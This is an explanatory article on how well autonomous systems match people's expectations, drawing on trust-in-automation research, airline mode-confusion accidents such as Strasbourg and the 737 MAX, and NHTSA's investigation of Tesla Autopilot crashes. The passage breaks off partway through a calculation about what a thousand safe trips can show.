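# How far autonomous systems can be made to match what people expect of them

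## What it means for a system to match what people expect

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that carries out a task by choosing its own actions, without a person directing each one. Examples include airliner autopilots, driverless taxis, and AI agents that book travel or edit software for a user. People who use these systems, or who share a road with them, form expectations about how they will behave, and sometimes the systems behave differently. An expectation mismatch is any difference between what a system does and what somebody expected of it.

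Mismatches can do harm whether people rely on a system too much or too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on when people rely on machines, distinguishes misuse, in which people rely on automation inappropriately, from disuse, in which they reject its capabilities. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Whether anyone can eliminate such mismatches depends partly on what counts as a match, and for whom.

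### Whose expectations, and in what situation

A stakeholder is anyone with a claim on how the system behaves, such as an operator or user, a bystander, a regulator, the developer, or the public. Stakeholders seldom expect the same thing. A passenger in a driverless taxi may want to arrive quickly, while a cyclist alongside wants the car to keep its distance. UN News (2026) reported that a UN regulation on automated driving requires performance at least as good as a competent human driver's. A car could meet that requirement and still surprise its passengers every day, because competent drivers differ a good deal in how they drive.

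Many of these expectations form before people use the system. Valentine, Smit and Kim (2021), in *Designing for calibrated trust*, interviewed 16 experts on automated vehicles and found that poor communication of the vehicles' capabilities and limits was a major obstacle to appropriate trust. Some of that communication has to happen inside the company, between data scientists and other staff. Much of the rest reaches buyers through advertisements, online forums and car dealers before they use the car.

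A situation is a set of circumstances in which the system has to act, described in as much detail as the purpose needs. Driving in rain is a situation, and so is turning across oncoming traffic in heavy rain at dusk. The draft guidance to the UN rules, GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, divides situations broadly into nominal, critical and failure (roughly, ordinary driving, driving when a collision threatens, and driving when something in the vehicle has broken). The level of detail matters because a system can look reliable across a broad category but perform poorly in a specific situation within it.

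Designers of automated vehicles state in advance the conditions in which they mean the system to work, such as roads, weather, speeds and times of day. They call these conditions the operational design domain. Standardland's *ODD*, an entry in a vocabulary of standards, gives the example of a vehicle that operates only within a set area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Under guidance from the University of York, the vehicle must also detect when the conditions no longer hold, and then either hand control to a human driver or bring itself to a state of minimum risk. Only a car at level 5, the top of the industry's scale of automation, has an unlimited domain, according to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*. The person inside any other automated vehicle may have little idea where its domain ends.

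People base their expectations of a system on a mental model, a working picture of how it behaves. That picture can be wrong even when the system works perfectly. *Breaching the Future* (Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues, 2019), a study of attitudes to autonomous homes, describes an imaginary resident called Donald whose windows open and close by themselves to regulate the temperature. The system follows its rules, but Donald does not know which variables it takes into account, so the windows seem to him to open at random. An engineer with the rules and the sensor readings could predict when the next one would open. Predictability, meaning how accurately someone can say in advance what a system will do, therefore always depends on both the system and the particular person.

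### Predictive and normative expectations

People's expectations of a system can be predictive, meaning what they think it will do, or normative, meaning what they think it ought to do. Basu (2023), in *The Ethics of Expectations*, offers a simple way to tell the two apart. A teacher can say that she expects her students to do the reading but does not believe they will, whereas it makes no sense for someone to say that they expect rain tomorrow but do not believe it will rain. The teacher's expectation is about what her students should do, so evidence that they will not do it does not refute her expectation.

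Other fields make a similar distinction. In her theory of social norms, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild* discusses, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri separates empirical expectations about how people do and will behave from normative ones. Lee and See collect definitions of trust, including two from a 1983 book by Bernard Barber, one about technically competent performance and the other about moral obligation.

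Suppose a refrigerator reorders whatever runs out. After a month, its owner knows that anything she finishes will arrive again two days later. When it reorders a birthday cake she had bought once, she isn't surprised, so the refrigerator has met her predictive expectation. But she also thinks it should ask before spending her money, and by that standard it has failed. The refrigerator could also skip an order because the family is away, which she might not have predicted but might approve of.

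Nilsson's group found both attitudes when they presented such scenarios, some rosy and some alarming, to 32 prospective users in workshops. Participants wanted to be able to understand what a system was doing and why, and they wanted it to respect the household's norms, coordinate with the people living there and leave them in control. The researchers used invented scenarios because people have trouble stating their everyday expectations when asked directly, and a scenario that violates an expectation reveals it. The method is good for finding out what people would object to, but it doesn't measure how often real systems do those things.

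Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues interviewed 33 practitioners who work on smart-home products at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Their paper, *From Rights to Rites* (2026), argues that many failures in the home involve no malfunction. In these cases the device behaves as designed, but the household finds it intrusive or disrespectful. The interviews cover only the makers, and households might describe the problems differently, but testing a device against its specification will not find such failures.

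In practice the two attitudes mix. As Basu points out, "I expect you to be on your best behaviour" is both a prediction and a demand. Something similar probably happens with machines, when a passenger who has taken a hundred smooth rides predicts another one and comes to feel entitled to it.

### Two ways to close a mismatch

When a system doesn't match an expectation, either the system or the expectation can change. To explain which one should, Basu borrows an illustration from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops for groceries from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his cart. If the detective's list doesn't match the cart, the detective has made a mistake and should correct the list. If the shopping list doesn't match the cart, the shopper has made the mistake. Predictive expectations resemble the detective's list, and normative ones are closer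 to the shopper's.

When people wrongly predict what a system will do, the natural remedy is to help them predict it better. Training, warnings, displays and a clear statement of the operational design domain all aim at this. When an industry consortium published common terms for describing such domains in April 2020, one stated purpose was to align users' expectations with what the vehicles can do, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *New Best Practice Establishes Commonly Defined Terms, Conceptual Framework for ADS ODD*. Designers can also make the system do what people already predict, which is often cheaper than retraining everybody. The practitioners whom Vishwarupe and colleagues interviewed did both after a product launch, adjusting how readily a device acted without being asked and how much it disclosed.

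Some limits on changing people's expectations have little to do with the quality of the instruction. An airline can train its pilots, but Valentine and colleagues note that the minimum requirement for operating a self-driving car is an ordinary driving licence. Pedestrians get no instruction at all. Better prediction also does not resolve a normative complaint. A notice on the refrigerator saying that it will buy cake again improves the owner's forecast but does not remove her objection. She might come to accept the purchases, but somebody would have to give her a reason. The residual mismatch is whatever remains after the available repairs to both the system and people's expectations.

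### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Saying how large a mismatch is requires measures of fit. The most widely used vocabulary comes from Lee and See, who define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Calibration is the correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and its capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust and can lead to misuse, while trust that falls short of them is distrust and can lead to disuse.

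Resolution is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in a machine's capability. It is poor when capability varies widely but trust barely changes. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular parts of the system or particular times. Functional specificity is high when a person trusts each mode or component according to what it can do, rather than having a single opinion of the whole system. Temporal specificity is high when trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability, including those caused by changes in the surroundings, rather than only the long-run trend.

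All of these carry over from trust to expectations, and they are easiest to see when the expectation is a number. Suppose a system succeeds 98% of the time in common situations, which make up 90% of its work, and 68% of the time in the remaining 10%. Its overall success rate is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%. Suppose also that a person has learned this overall rate and expects it in every situation. Over a thousand tasks, the results are as follows.

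| | Common situations | Rare situations | All situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Actual success rate | 98% | 68% | 95% |
| Expected success rate | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Failures the person expects | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Actual failures | 18 | 32 | 50 |

The person's expectation is perfectly calibrated overall because it matches the system's average success rate, but it has no resolution because it is the same for common and rare situations. In common situations, the person underestimates the success rate by 3 percentage points, which does little harm. In rare ones, the person overestimates it by 27 points, and the system fails more than six times as often as expected. The two errors cancel out on average because common situations are nine times as numerous.

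Expecting the same success rate everywhere does practical damage when a person has to decide what to check. Suppose people check the system's work whenever they expect a success rate below 90%. Someone who expects 95% everywhere never checks anything, so all 50 failures go through. Someone who knows the two separate rates checks only the 100 rare tasks, which cover 32 of the 50 failures. Someone who expects 90% in common situations and 60% in rare ones has too low an average, 87%, but checks the same 100 tasks and covers the same 32 failures. Resolution can therefore be worth more than calibration when deciding what to check.

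Improving the system does not necessarily help. If engineers raise the success rate from 98% to 99% in common situations but not in rare ones, the overall rate rises to 95.9%. A person who updates their expectations to match that rate is then nearly 28 points too confident in the rare situations, slightly more than before.

Learning the rate for each situation separately may not solve the problem, because the rare 10% may itself be a mixture, such as night driving that goes well and roadworks that go badly. Each situation can be divided further, but this leaves less data for each part, and it is provably impossible to guarantee calibration in every situation.

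People also differ in how they use what they know. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to circumstances. The automation's reliability stayed constant in that part of the experiment, so the result is not a direct test of this idea, but it counts against the assumption that lowering people's trust will make them watch more carefully.

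### Predictability and adaptability

The discussion so far has been about fixed systems, whose success rates an observer could learn over time. But many autonomous systems are valuable because they change what they do. Adaptability is a system's ability to change its behaviour to suit a situation, including one its designers did not foresee, and it seems to conflict with predictability.

Gary Klein, David Woods, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and Paul Feltovich gave the standard statement of the problem in a 2004 article on what machines would need to work as members of a team. Teammates plan their actions around what they think the others will do, so each has to be reasonably predictable to the rest. They warned that making automated agents more adaptable might also make them less predictable, and that operators might be reluctant to adjust their habits to a system that kept adjusting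 to them.

A heating timer that switches on at six depends on the clock, and a user's mental model of it can be stated in one sentence. A thermostat that learns when people are at home depends on weeks of comings and goings that nobody in the house remembers in full, and what it records this month affects what it does next month. Nilsson and colleagues cite research in which users of the Nest thermostat, which works roughly like this, often had difficulty understanding its behaviour. The 2004 warning is therefore plausible, but it was a tentative argument, and testing it requires finding out what people can actually foresee, which questionnaires on perceived predictability measure only in part.

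Vishwarupe and colleagues identified a tension between personalisation and predictability among the smart-home practitioners too. They link it to the complaint that a device that learns can feel like surveillance, which is a normative objection at least as much as a predictive one. The designers usually responded by asking for consent in stages and limiting learning in sensitive areas, which meant giving up some adaptability.

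Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, proposed that users should be able to see what an automated agent is doing and what it will do next, and to redirect it easily when they see a need. An operator whose display continually forecasts the agent's actions does not need a complete mental model of the system. This helps people who can see the display and have time to read it.

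Part of the tension also comes from confusing predictions of a system's actions with predictions of the outcome. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, asks the reader to imagine being driven to the airport by a local friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict which way the car will go at each junction, but can be confident before getting in that they will reach the airport. Similarly, a weak chess player trying to guess Garry Kasparov's next move can only pick the move that looks best to them, and would make the same guess for a lesser grandmaster in the same position. Believing that Kasparov is the stronger of the two therefore changes only the forecast of who wins, not the forecast of any move.

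A system does not need intelligence to produce a predictable result through unpredictable actions. A reader who commented on the essay observed that someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The temperature stays steady because the heating adjusts to these conditions.

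Adaptability can make a system's results more predictable while making its actions less predictable. If a driver always takes the same road to the airport, the passenger knows every turn but may miss the flight when a bridge closes. A driver who takes another route when that happens is harder to predict but more likely to arrive on time. Lee and See make a similar point about organisations, where trust allows people to replace fixed procedures with expectations about what others can achieve.

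But to predict the result, the passenger in *Belief in Intelligence* has to know that the friend wants them to make the flight, can plan a route well enough to get there, and knows the city. Knowing that a driver is skilful is no use without knowing where the driver is going. If Anyone Builds It's *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* makes the same point about minds in general, since two minds that are extremely good at steering often steer to different destinations. Confidence in the friend's skill can also be right on most days and badly wrong in a flood, just as the 95% figure was wrong in the rare situations.

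Stakeholders can also care about what a system does on the way to a result. A passenger who arrives on time, as she predicted, still has good reason to complain if the driver ran three red lights. A cyclist waiting beside the car at a junction needs to know whether it is about to turn across her path, not whether it will reach the airport.

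## Airline pilots and cockpit automation

Airline pilots train on the particular type of aircraft they fly and have to pass regular checks, so an airliner's cockpit is a good place to see whether instruction can make people's expectations match a system. Pilots still report automation surprises, events in which automation does something its operator did not expect.

### The same input in different modes

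Many of these surprises involve modes, the settings that determine how an automated system interprets an input and what target it pursues. An autopilot in altitude-hold mode keeps the aircraft level, while in vertical speed mode it climbs or descends at the rate the pilot has set. Mode confusion occurs when an operator believes the system is in one mode but it is in another, so even someone who understands every mode can wrongly predict what the system will do. It also happens to drivers of partly automated cars.

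Pilots of the Airbus A320 in the early 1990s could command a descent by angle or by rate. The same knob set either value, and the same small window displayed it. A separate button switched between the two modes.

| | Flight path angle mode | Vertical speed mode |
|---|---|---|
| Display in 1992 | -3.3 | -33 |
| Meaning | Descend at an angle of 3.3° | Descend at 3,300 feet per minute |
| Effect of one click of the knob | 0.1° | 100 feet per minute |
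| Display after a later change | -3.3 | -3300 |

The button also changed how the autopilot steered left and right, because the designers had paired vertical speed with heading, and flight path angle with track over the ground. A pilot who stayed in heading mode to follow a controller's instructions therefore stayed in vertical speed mode as well.

### The crash near Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an A320 of the French airline Air Inter began its final descent towards Strasbourg at the correct distance from the airport. It hit a mountain 58 seconds later, and 87 of the 96 people on board died. The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) gives the captain's planned descent angle as 3.3°. The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute, compared with about 800 feet per minute for the published approach.

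These figures are consistent with a single wrong mode. At 140 knots, a typical approach speed, an aircraft covers about 14,200 feet per minute, so on a 3.3° slope it descends at 14,200 × tan 3.3°, or roughly 820 feet per minute. The crew was flying at about 190 knots, at which the planned angle would have meant some 1,100 feet per minute, ignoring wind. The aircraft was therefore sinking three times as fast as the captain's planned angle required at that speed, and four times as fast as the published approach required.

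The Commission could not prove what had happened in the cockpit, but in its chapter on the *Direct Causes of the Accident* it called it "quite probable" that the crew had misunderstood the vertical mode or set the wrong value. The captain may have forgotten to change modes, or pressed an identical button, beside the knob, that switched the altitude display to metres. Or he may have meant to use vertical speed but dialled in the number from his briefing. The Commission considered a fault in the control panel very improbable. If the Commission was right, the autopilot did what its settings required, and an engineer reading the panel could have predicted the descent.

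The crew also had almost a minute to notice. The nose dropped steeply, the vertical speed reading turned amber and the aircraft accelerated. Twenty-eight seconds before impact, the captain extended the airbrakes to slow down, apparently without asking why the speed was rising. Both pilots were busy lining up with the runway after a late change of plan and left the descent to the autopilot. The flight director, which shows pilots how to steer onto the selected path, looked normal because the aircraft was on that path.

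This captain was wary of the A320. He had put off moving to it for as long as he could, had flown it for only 162 hours, and had recently been shaken by an unexplained rapid descent. The Commission nevertheless thought he had almost total confidence in the standard autopilot modes, which resembled those he knew from other aircraft. Trusting some modes more than others could not help him if he was wrong about which one was active. The Commission also pointed out that every pilot needs some such confidence, because one without it would have to check every instrument continuously.

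*Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) reproduced the error suspected in the Strasbourg crash in a simulator. Twelve airline pilots flew a series of approaches, calling out settings for an experimenter to enter. On the fourth approach, the experimenter selected vertical speed mode when the pilot had asked for a flight path angle. One pilot noticed at once, and another took over after losing about 1,500 feet. Six took over only after losing about 2,800 feet, which would have been too late at Strasbourg, and four hit the simulated ground. Only the pilot who noticed at once recognized that the mode was wrong. Some of the others saw the speed building up and asked for airbrakes, which the Strasbourg captain had also used.

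Neither age nor flying hours made a significant difference. But none of the twelve pilots had flown an A320, and the experimenters had deliberately misled them about the purpose of the study. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how easily pilots can miss the error than of how often A320 crews would miss it.

### How often automation surprises pilots

Accidents are a poor guide to how common surprises are, because most surprises do no damage. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, collected everyday cases by sending a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline. They asked when the flight management system, the computer that helps to plan and fly the route, had surprised the pilots. The 135 who replied had flown the type for an average of 944 hours. Sarter and Woods found a broadly similar pattern to an earlier survey by Earl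 Wiener, in which about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year's experience agreed that the automation still surprised them.

The descriptions are more informative than the ratings. Pilots sent in 38 reports about the calculations behind vertical navigation, the mode in which the computer works out the descent path. They could not picture this path, so they could not always anticipate how the aircraft would follow it. One crew had levelled off at 29,000 feet on a controller's instruction but left the planned 31,000 feet in the computer. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer commanded a descent rate of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its path.

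Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that no pilot had commanded. For example, the 737 leaves vertical speed mode by itself if the selected climb or descent takes the airspeed out of its target range. This simple form of adaptability protects the aircraft's speed, but the aircraft may then climb or descend at a very different rate from the one the pilot chose.

Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft during 15 simulator sessions. The pilots soon mastered routine procedures, but in the last sessions many still struggled with unusual situations. A pilot might describe what the automatic throttles did during a normal takeoff but be unable to work out what they would do in an aborted one. The pilots' mental models worked in the situations they met most often, so they had little reason to find out where those models failed.

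Pilots can't report on a questionnaire what they failed to notice, but eye tracking can reveal some of it. *Automation Monitoring* (2000), a set of slides, describes the design of a study whose results Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published in 2007. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator for an hour, from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers recorded where the pilots looked and afterwards tested their understanding of the automation. The pilots looked at basic readings such as speed and altitude much more than at the indications of what the automation was doing, and they often missed mode changes. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, cite the 2007 results as evidence that a person can look at an indication without understanding it.

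*Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts, 2017) surveyed a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots, who experienced about three automation surprises a year on average. Fewer than 10% of the cases the researchers reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. These rates are low for one pilot, but 5,000 pilots would experience about 15,000 surprises a year, of which perhaps as many as 1,500 would lead to an undesired state.

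Surprises were more common among less experienced pilots, during duty periods of more than eight hours, and with more complex control modes. De Boer and Hurts attributed them more to the complexity of the system and its interface than to errors in pilots' thinking. That supports the idea that adding capabilities makes a system somewhat less predictable, although pilots might also use the complex modes in more demanding parts of a flight, which could explain some of the surprises.

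The true number of mismatches is probably higher than surveys suggest, because pilots can report only the surprises they noticed and still remember. Most of the pilots in Johnson and Pritchett's simulator knew that something was wrong but not that the mode was wrong. If the same thing happened on a real flight and they corrected it by hand, they might never report a mode error. Response bias could have the opposite effect, since 85% of the pilots Sarter and Woods approached did not answer, and those with a surprise to report may have been more likely to reply.

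### Less practice for harder interventions

In the 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why some of these problems could get worse as automation improves. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, and leave people to watch for trouble and take over when the automation cannot handle a situation. But people's attention tends to lapse within about half an hour when they watch something in which almost nothing happens. Their skills also fade without use. Operators who control a process by hand get constant practice and stay aware of its current state. Operators who step in once a year lack that practice and awareness, and they step in when conditions are abnormal and demand more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs anyone to intervene, might require the greatest investment in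 training.

Her argument does not imply that automation makes flying more dangerous overall. Suppose a system fails 100 times and its operators rescue it 90 times, leaving 10 accidents. Engineers then reduce the failures to 10, but the operators get so little practice that they rescue the system only 7 times, leaving 3 accidents. The improved system is much safer, but each failure is three times as likely to end in an accident.

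Simulators can restore some of the lost practice, but only for faults that somebody has thought of. Pilots get little of it on ordinary flights. At a discussion reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, one audience member complained that the industry expects crews to deal with malfunctions by flying manually, yet normally requires them to leave the automation on from takeoff until a few minutes before landing.

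Automation can also help most when pilots have little to do and create extra tasks when they are busy, a pattern Sarter and Woods call "clumsy automation", using Wiener's term. At Strasbourg, the late change of approach left the crew a few minutes to enter a new procedure, follow the controller's turns and prepare the aircraft for landing. A pilot with plenty of time might have caught the wrong mode by reading the display.

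### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots in the Strasbourg crash probably misunderstood what the aircraft would do, whereas Boeing misjudged how pilots would act in the 737 MAX.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up when the wing already met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which countered this by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. In the original version, a high reading from either of two sensors could activate MCAS. If a pilot used the trim switches to raise the nose and the reading stayed high, MCAS lowered the nose again after five seconds.

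Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS shortly after takeoff on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examined how Boeing had assessed the danger in advance. Following guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, correct it immediately, and carry out a memorised procedure that includes switching off the electric trim. On this basis Boeing classified the hazard as "major", the second lowest of four grades.

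One assumption was that these memory procedures "shall be followed". That wording states a rule, but the safety assessment required a prediction of what pilots would do. A manufacturer, like the teacher in Basu's example, can reasonably hold that trained pilots ought to do something without having good evidence that they will.

Boeing tested its assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor failure that might cause the movement. On the real flights, the bad sensor also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by vibrating the control column, and triggered messages that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings differed. Boeing's pilots therefore had one clear problem to solve, while the airline crews had several at once and no tool to help them decide which to deal with first.

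On the flight before the Lion Air accident, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. The captain switched off the electric trim, turned it back on, and switched it off for good when the problem returned. The crew finished the flight using manual trim. The crew of Lion Air flight 610 countered more than 20 automatic nose-down movements over six minutes but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim. Recorded data suggest that the switches were no longer in the cutout position about half a minute before impact, and MCAS acted again.

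Regulators had tried to correct pilots' expectations before the Ethiopian crash. In November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air accident, the FAA ordered that the flight manual describe more fully what a faulty sensor could do and how to respond. The new text did not prevent the Ethiopian crash. The NTSB worked from preliminary information and did not set out to judge the crews. When it published its recommendations, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the issue was the gap between the assumptions behind the design and what happened to real crews.

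The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure when they predict how pilots will respond. It also asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing such predictions, and standards for displays that direct pilots to the most urgent action. Boeing also changed the software before the MAX returned to service. The new version compares both sensors and does not keep repeating its nose-down command, so much less depends on how quickly a pilot recognises the problem.

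### What changed, and whether surprises became rarer

Airbus's change to the A320 display made the two descent modes much harder to confuse. Within weeks of the Strasbourg crash, the French authorities also warned airlines about the confusion, and the Commission endorsed that warning in its *Recommendations Concerning the Crew*. In its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface*, the Commission also asked for clearer mode indications on all new aircraft and for certification rules that took account of likely human error. It did not believe that training alone could prevent a repeat, because any crew's cross-checking can fail.

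Other reforms took a similar approach. After a crash at Nagoya in Japan and other incidents, the FAA (1996) reviewed how crews interact with automated flight decks. An industry safety plan, *SE034*, called for conspicuous signals of mode changes, such as blinking, coloured or boxed text. In 2013 the FAA adopted a certification rule requiring the behaviour of cockpit equipment to be predictable and unambiguous to the crew. But conspicuous signals have limits. The A320 in the Strasbourg crash already drew a box around each new mode for ten seconds, but a pilot had to look almost directly at the text to read it.

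Some training now assumes that surprises will happen and teaches pilots to recover from them. *Recovery from startle and surprise* surveyed 239 airline pilots about the "Reset Method", a recovery technique they use in normal operations. Because the survey covered pilots' opinions of the method, it cannot establish how well they perform when something goes wrong.

Another kind of fix limits the consequences of a surprise without preventing it. A ground proximity warning system sounds an alarm when an aircraft is at risk of hitting terrain. Air Inter had not fitted one to its A320s, partly because early versions had produced so many false alarms in trials. The Commission calculated that an alarm would have sounded about 18 seconds before the Strasbourg impact. Pilots typically needed five or six seconds to react, and the autopilot needed another seven to stop the descent. The crew might therefore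 have survived, although the Commission cautioned that pilots sometimes dismiss such alarms when they are convinced nothing is wrong.

The FAA's accident account, *Airbus A320-111*, gives figures that suggest ground proximity warnings work. In the five years before the FAA required the warning system, US airlines averaged 2.8 accidents a year in which a controllable aircraft flew into the ground. From 1979 to 1989, they had three in total. Other improvements in those years may have contributed to the decline.

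It is much less clear, even in 2026, whether surprises themselves have become rarer. Nobody appears to have asked comparable groups of pilots the same questions over the decades. Wiener asked whether pilots agreed that automation surprised them, while de Boer and Hurts estimated how many times a year it did, so their results cannot be compared to find a trend. Accident rates cannot show whether surprises are rarer either, because a terrain warning can prevent a crash while the pilot is still mistaken about the automation's mode.

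## Drivers and Tesla's Autopilot

Unlike an airline pilot, someone who buys a car with driver assistance mostly learns how it behaves by using it. Tesla's Autopilot is an unusually well-documented example because the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) spent almost three years investigating crashes involving it. In April 2024 the agency concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

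### What a Level 2 system leaves to the driver

The car industry grades automation on a scale from 0 to 5. A Level 2 system steers, accelerates and brakes, but only in certain driving environments. The driver has to keep watching the road and take over when the system cannot cope, whether or not it gives a warning.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) explains that Autopilot combines two functions. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle in front. Autosteer detects lane markings and keeps the car between them. On a quiet highway, the driver may have nothing to do but watch for a long time, which Bainbridge argued people do badly.

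Tesla has long maintained that Autopilot is not self-driving and requires a fully attentive driver (The Washington Times, 2024). Like Boeing's assumption about pilots, this requirement may not predict how drivers will behave.

### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

In 2016 a Tesla Model S drove under a tractor-trailer crossing its path in Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. According to AgriNews (2023), NHTSA closed its investigation of the crash without seeking a recall, although it criticised how Tesla marketed Autopilot. More Teslas then hit emergency vehicles parked on highways. The agency opened a new investigation in 2021 and expanded it in June 2022 under the reference EA22002.

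NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes how investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. For 446 crashes between January 2018 and August 2022, they studied event data recorders, computer logs and video from the cars' cameras. For the other 510, from the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some.

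| | Detailed set | Supplementary set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 53 | 92 | 145 |
| Driver apparently cancelled Autosteer by accident | 55 | 56 | 111 |
| Set aside | 195 | 294 | 489 |
| All crashes | 446 | 510 | 956 |

NHTSA set aside about half the crashes, mostly because it had too little data, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was not fully in use. That group also included 75 crashes involving a test version of Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system.

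The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people. For 109 crashes in the detailed set, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. A car travelling at 70 miles per hour covers more than 500 feet in five seconds. Investigators could also reconstruct the driver's response in 135 incidents. The driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82% of them, and steered that late or not at all in 78%. In July 2023, seven years after the fatal crash in Florida, a Model Y struck the side of a turning tractor-trailer in Warrenton, Virginia, in another fatal crash.

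These percentages describe only drivers who crashed. A driver who sees a parked fire engine and brakes in time is not in the sample, so the percentages don't measure how often Autopilot users in general stop paying attention. Many of the crashes, however, involved hazards a driver had time to see. Late braking is also only indirect evidence of what drivers expected, because a driver reading a text message may know that the car can fail to detect a parked truck. NHTSA inferred the gap in expectations from drivers' behaviour and the design of the system.

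In 55 crashes in the detailed set, drivers may have switched off Autosteer without knowing it. These are closer to a direct case of drivers wrongly predicting what the car would do. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but the cruise control kept running, so the car held its speed as it drifted out of its lane. In 43 cases it crashed less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. This is mode confusion, like the error the crew probably made near Strasbourg, but those pilots had almost a minute to notice.

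Drivers used Autosteer on slippery roads, where Tesla recommended against it. The car let them switch it on anyway, and a driver might well take that as a sign that it would work.

NHTSA could not establish how often cars using Autopilot crash. Tesla's cars report crashes automatically, but mostly those that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of crashes reported to the police in 2021 involved an airbag. The car also needs a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna to send a report. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not learned of through these automatic reports. Most other manufacturers relied on customers to report crashes, so comparing their crash counts with Tesla's would have been misleading. The investigation therefore supports a conclusion about how these crashes happened, but not about whether Autopilot made driving more or less dangerous overall.

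### Attention checks, steering and the name

NHTSA compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier". Autopilot was easy to switch on and took firm control of the car, but did little to check that the driver was watching. It checked for hands on the steering wheel, but some drivers found this check easy to fool, according to AgriNews. Drivers could also pass the check without paying attention, and NHTSA noted that drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's criteria for engagement.

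Autopilot's steering also discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. When they tried to adjust the car's path by hand, Autopilot resisted, and Autosteer then switched off. The other systems that NHTSA tested paused their lane centring while the driver steered and resumed it afterwards. A Tesla driver who wanted to give a cyclist more room had to push against the wheel and then switch Autosteer back on, so it was easier to leave the steering alone.

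NHTSA's third concern was that the name "Autopilot" suggests drivers are not in control and may lead them to trust the system too much. Other manufacturers generally used words such as "assist" or "team", which imply that the driver and the car work together.

Surveys give this argument some support. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by US insurers, published a survey of more than 2,000 drivers. The institute gave drivers the names of five Level 2 systems but not the brands that sold them. 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other four. Six per cent thought it would be safe to nap while using Autopilot. But Autopilot was already famous, so some drivers probably answered from what they had seen in the news or in advertisements.

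The institute's 2022 survey of regular users suggests that the name is only part of the explanation. Of Autopilot users, 42% were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 53% of users of Super Cruise, a General Motors system with a less suggestive name, and 12% of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise lets people drive with their hands off the wheel on certain roads, and doing this daily may shape their expectations more than a name does.

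### What a thousand safe trips can show

Drivers may not correct a wrong impression of the system by using it, because serious failures are rare and they mostly see it work.

Suppose that a system fails on a fixed proportion of trips, p, and that a failure on one trip does not affect the next. The chance of making n trips without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 1,000 trips without one, a driver can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have given such a clean record less than a 5% chance. The limit is the value of p at which

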